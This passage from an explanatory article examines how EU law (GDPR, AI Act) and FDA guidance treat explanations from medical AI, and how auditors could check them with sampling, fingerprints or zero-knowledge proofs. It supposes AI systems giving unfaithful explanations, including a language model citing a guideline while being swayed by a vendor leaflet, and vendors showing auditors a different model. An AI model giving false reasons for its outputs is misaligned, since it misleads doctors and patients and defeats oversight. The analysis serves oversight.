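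Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company with this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The procedure gives an independent body the secret information, which it would need to check an explanation. But the Court described the authority's task as balancing rights, and didn't instruct it to test whether the explanation matches the system. An authority that wanted to test this could use its general power under the GDPR to obtain all the information it needs for its work.

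This right may matter less in medicine than in banking, because the judgment concerns decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. If a doctor considers the pneumonia alarm and then makes her own diagnosis, that probably isn't such a decision. But in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could try the same argument about an alarm that doctors nearly always follow.

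The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment under medical device law counts as high-risk. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

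The word "correct" in Article 13 applies to the system's instructions, not to each explanation the system gives. The instructions only have to describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", so Article 13 doesn't require every system to provide explanations. A hospital could still argue that an unfaithful explanation breaks the rule, because nobody can properly interpret an alarm that comes with a false reason. This reading is plausible, but courts haven't tested it because the rule doesn't apply yet.

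Another part of Article 13 may help doctors more. It requires the instructions to list known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy. A maker that knew about the scanner fault would have to disclose it, whatever explanations the screen showed.

People affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*. Unlike the GDPR judgment, Article 86 also covers cases where a person makes the decision based on a system's output. It doesn't contain the words "actually applied", although a court might well decide that a false explanation can't be meaningful. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable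 people to challenge decisions effectively, which they can hardly do if they are given the wrong reason.

Most patients won't benefit from Article 86. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for credit assessment and recruitment, while medical devices come under Annex I. However, Annex III as adopted in 2024 also lists systems for triaging emergency patients. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and an article published by AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may limit its practical effect.

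The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Rule | Does it cover the pneumonia alarm? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Yes | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 13 | Yes, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 (2 December 2027 for Annex III systems) |
| Article 86 | No, unless it also falls under Annex III | Probably 2 December 2027 |

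The last date is uncertain. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 113*, which sets the dates, the delay covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so someone could argue that it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The counterargument is that Article 86 depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems, which are delayed.

Article 13 could also change for medical devices before it takes effect. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports a Commission proposal to make medical device law the main set of rules for these devices.

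Article 5 is the only one of the three that already applies to the pneumonia alarm. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A seller that invented reasons to make doctors accept dangerous diagnoses might break this rule, but an explanation method that misled doctors by accident probably wouldn't. A case against a seller in Tekkesinoglu's grey area between accident and intent would also be hard to prove.

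### The American test of independent review

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. Fourth, its maker must intend professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

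The pneumonia alarm fails the first criterion because it analyzes X-rays, so it remains a device however good its explanations are. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device. But a program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results could qualify for the exemption, and a developer might build such a program on a language model.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that isn't legally binding, describes what professionals need for such a review. The FDA recommends that developers:

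- name the intended users and patients;
- identify the medical information the software needs;
- describe in plain language how they built and validated it, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- show relevant facts about the individual patient, and point out anything missing or unexpected in the data.

The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that people are especially likely to rely too much on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

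### Does the exemption reward a plausible basis?

The test works well when the basis is something outside the software. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to published guidelines, and shows how the patient meets the criteria for each treatment. A doctor can check those criteria against the guidelines.

It works less well for a language model that recommends a drug and then cites a guideline. Suppose the guideline lists drugs A and B as equally good, and the model chose A because its prompt included a leaflet from A's manufacturer. The doctor can confirm that A is in the guideline, which protects the patient from a bad drug, but she won't learn why the model preferred A to B. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and omit nothing material, so a developer who knew about the leaflet's influence ought to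 disclose it, but one who had never tested for it wouldn't know. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't recommend a fidelity test for this criterion.

Developers have a commercial reason to provide a basis that looks easy to review. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the January 2026 guidance lets companies sell more products without prior FDA review. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises companies that want to stay outside device regulation to invest above all in labels and interfaces that support independent clinical judgement.

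This advice is reasonable, and clear labels help doctors. It doesn't show that any company has made up the basis for its product's recommendations. But a convincing basis can exempt a product from the FDA review that might have found the basis to be false. The exemption also depends on the assumption that professionals who can review a recommendation won't rely on it too heavily. Results from radiologists who used GPT-4 cast doubt on that assumption, so it needs testing for each product.

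### What an auditor would need

A regulator given the explanations "the shadow raised the alarm" and "the scanner type raised the alarm" can't tell which one is faithful without running the model. Some regulators could get the access they need to do this. Article 74 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets national authorities demand a high-risk system's source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks haven't settled the matter.

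An auditor could take a random sample of past cases, rerun the model on altered inputs and apply a fidelity test to each explanation. If a share e of the explanations are unfaithful, the chance that n random checks find none of them is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of explanations are unfaithful, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 1% are unfaithful, it takes 299 checks. This assumes that the test detects every unfaithful explanation, which no existing test is guaranteed to do. The hospital would also have to keep each patient's inputs, the explanation the doctor saw, and the exact version of the model.

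The company might give the auditor a different model from the one doctors use, much as in fairwashing. A digital fingerprint would make this harder. The company would run the model's file through a standard program that produces a short code, and deposit the code with the regulator before hospitals start using the model. If anyone later changed even one number in the file, the program would almost certainly produce a different code.

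To compare fingerprints, the auditor must see the model file, which the company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could avoid this. The company would prove, roughly, that the model with a given fingerprint produced a given output from a patient's data, and that the agreed explanation method, applied to that model, produced the explanation the patient received. The patient's lawyer could verify the proof without seeing the model. This would ease the conflict between explanations and trade secrets, which the Court of Justice left to authorities to balance case by case.

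Such a proof would show where an explanation came from, but not that it is faithful. If LIME approximates a model badly, a proof that the company ran LIME correctly is still valid. The company could also try several methods and prove only the result it liked, unless it had registered its method in advance. With a language model, the proof would show that the model wrote a rationale, but not that the rationale describes how the model reached its answer.

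The proof also has to be tied to the real decision. A company could generate proofs with one model while showing doctors the output of another, so the hospital's system would have to reject any output without a valid proof. Even then, someone could enter the wrong patient data. Producing a proof also takes far more computing than running the model, which makes the method hard to use with large neural networks.

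For many hospitals, a trusted auditor with direct access would be simpler. The auditor can also run a fidelity test, which the basic proof doesn't include.
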